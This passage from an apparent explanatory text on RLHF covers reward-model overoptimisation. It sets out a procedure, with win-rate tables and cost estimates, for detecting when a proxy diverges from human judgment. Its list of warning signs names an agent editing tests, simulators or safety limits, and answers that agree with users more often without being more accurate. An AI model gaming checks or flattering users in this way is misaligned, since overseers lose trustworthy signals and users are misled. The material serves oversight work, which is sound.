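Their remedy is to limit how capable the agent is or how hard it optimises. They use the usual RLHF objective, but put a weight λ on the proxy reward instead of a weight τ on the KL penalty (λ = 1/τ), so a larger λ means harder optimisation. They prove that even with very few bits, some proxy and some positive λ will beat the uninformed starting point, provided that some of the equally promising starting policies are in fact better than others. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*. Too little optimisation wastes the information in the proxy, while too much leads to catastrophe. The theorem proves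 only that a good combination exists, so a developer still has to find λ, and the proxy they already have may not work. The result is consistent with the advice to let the divergence budget grow only as the number of comparisons grows.

Early stopping is another way to limit optimisation. Both approaches also limit how useful the system can be, so Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer could react to what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorems don't cover such updates, and they leave the question of when these prevent a catastrophe to future work.

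### A procedure for checking

A developer can find out whether a proxy has become too weak, and whether cost is the reason, in five steps:

1. Before training, write down which signal would be best if human judgments were free and instant. If it is the one already in use, cost hasn't weakened the proxy.
2. Save several versions of the policy during training, and have people compare each with the starting model. Keep these comparisons out of the training data.
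3. Calculate the win rate that the proxy predicts for each version, and compare it with the win rate that people give.
4. Take a random sample of the same pairs and have new judges spend much longer on them, without seeing the earlier verdicts. For specialist work, use experts with search and AI tools.
5. Work out what it would cost to train on the better judgments, and decide whether half that price would change the plan.

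The third step can give a warning before the policy visibly gets worse. With a reward model, the predicted win rate is the average Bradley-Terry probability over all pairs. Suppose 100 human comparisons per version give these results:

| Saved version | Predicted win rate | Human win rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% | 63% | 2 points |
| 2 | 72% | 68% | 4 points |
| 3 | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
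| 4 | 83% | 66% | 17 points |
| 5 | 87% | 60% | 27 points |

Each human win rate has a standard error of nearly five points, so the drop from 70% to 66% could easily be chance, but the 17-point gap in the same row is more than three standard errors. The developer should stop there, read some of the answers and probably go back to the third version.

The fourth step helps to find the cause:

| Result of the slower check | Likely problem | Response |
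| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow and quick judges agree with each other and contradict the proxy | The proxy | Buy more ordinary comparisons, if the price allows |
| Ordinary judges reach different verdicts when they have more time | The time limit | Buy fewer judgments and allow longer for each |
| Only experts with tools reach different verdicts | The judges' competence | Pay for experts, or simplify the work |
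| Slow experts agree with the proxy and contradict quick judges | The quick judgments | Keep the proxy and watch for cheating |

Win rates are a better basis for these comparisons than single verdicts, because two careful people often disagree about a pair anyway.

Some signs of divergence don't need a formal test:

- Users' clicks improve while experienced testers become uneasy, as happened with GPT-4o.
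- Answers get longer, or agree with the user more often, without becoming more accurate.
- The model passes the tests it trained on much more often than new tests that it has never seen.
- An agent edits tests, simulators or safety limits that its task gave it no reason to touch.
- Ratings straight after an answer rise, while ratings from the same users a month later fall.

The everyday assistant's developer has already set aside five checks of 100 comparisons each and a final check of 500, which cover the second step. For the fourth step, new judges could spend 35 minutes on each of 200 pairs from the final check. At $12 an hour plus the one-third fee, this would cost about $1,870, the same as about 930 ordinary comparisons. If these slower judges disagreed with the quick ones on 30% of the pairs, a ten-point difference between the two groups' win rates would be 2.6 standard errors. The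 developer could pay for the slower judging by having people settle 930 fewer of the disputed pairs, which would lower the reward model's accuracy by about a tenth of a point.

This developer can afford to have people settle only some of the 6,000 pairs on which the AI judges disagree. At half the price, people could settle many more, which would improve the training data without changing the oversight scheme. Free human judgments would make a bigger difference on matters of taste, where the developer would use people for every pair. It would still use the AI judge for facts that a search can confirm.

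For the tax assistant, customers' clicks would be a poor training signal even if the developer could not afford accountants, because a customer may not learn that a deduction was wrong until the tax authority writes months later. The developer should worry more about the accountants' seven-minute checks. Suppose those checks miss a serious mistake in 10% of the answers they pass. If other accountants spend an hour on each of 30 passed answers, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one with a serious mistake, assuming an hour is enough to spot it. At $120 an hour including the fee, this costs $3,600. If they find several, the developer should spend the same budget on fewer, longer checks.
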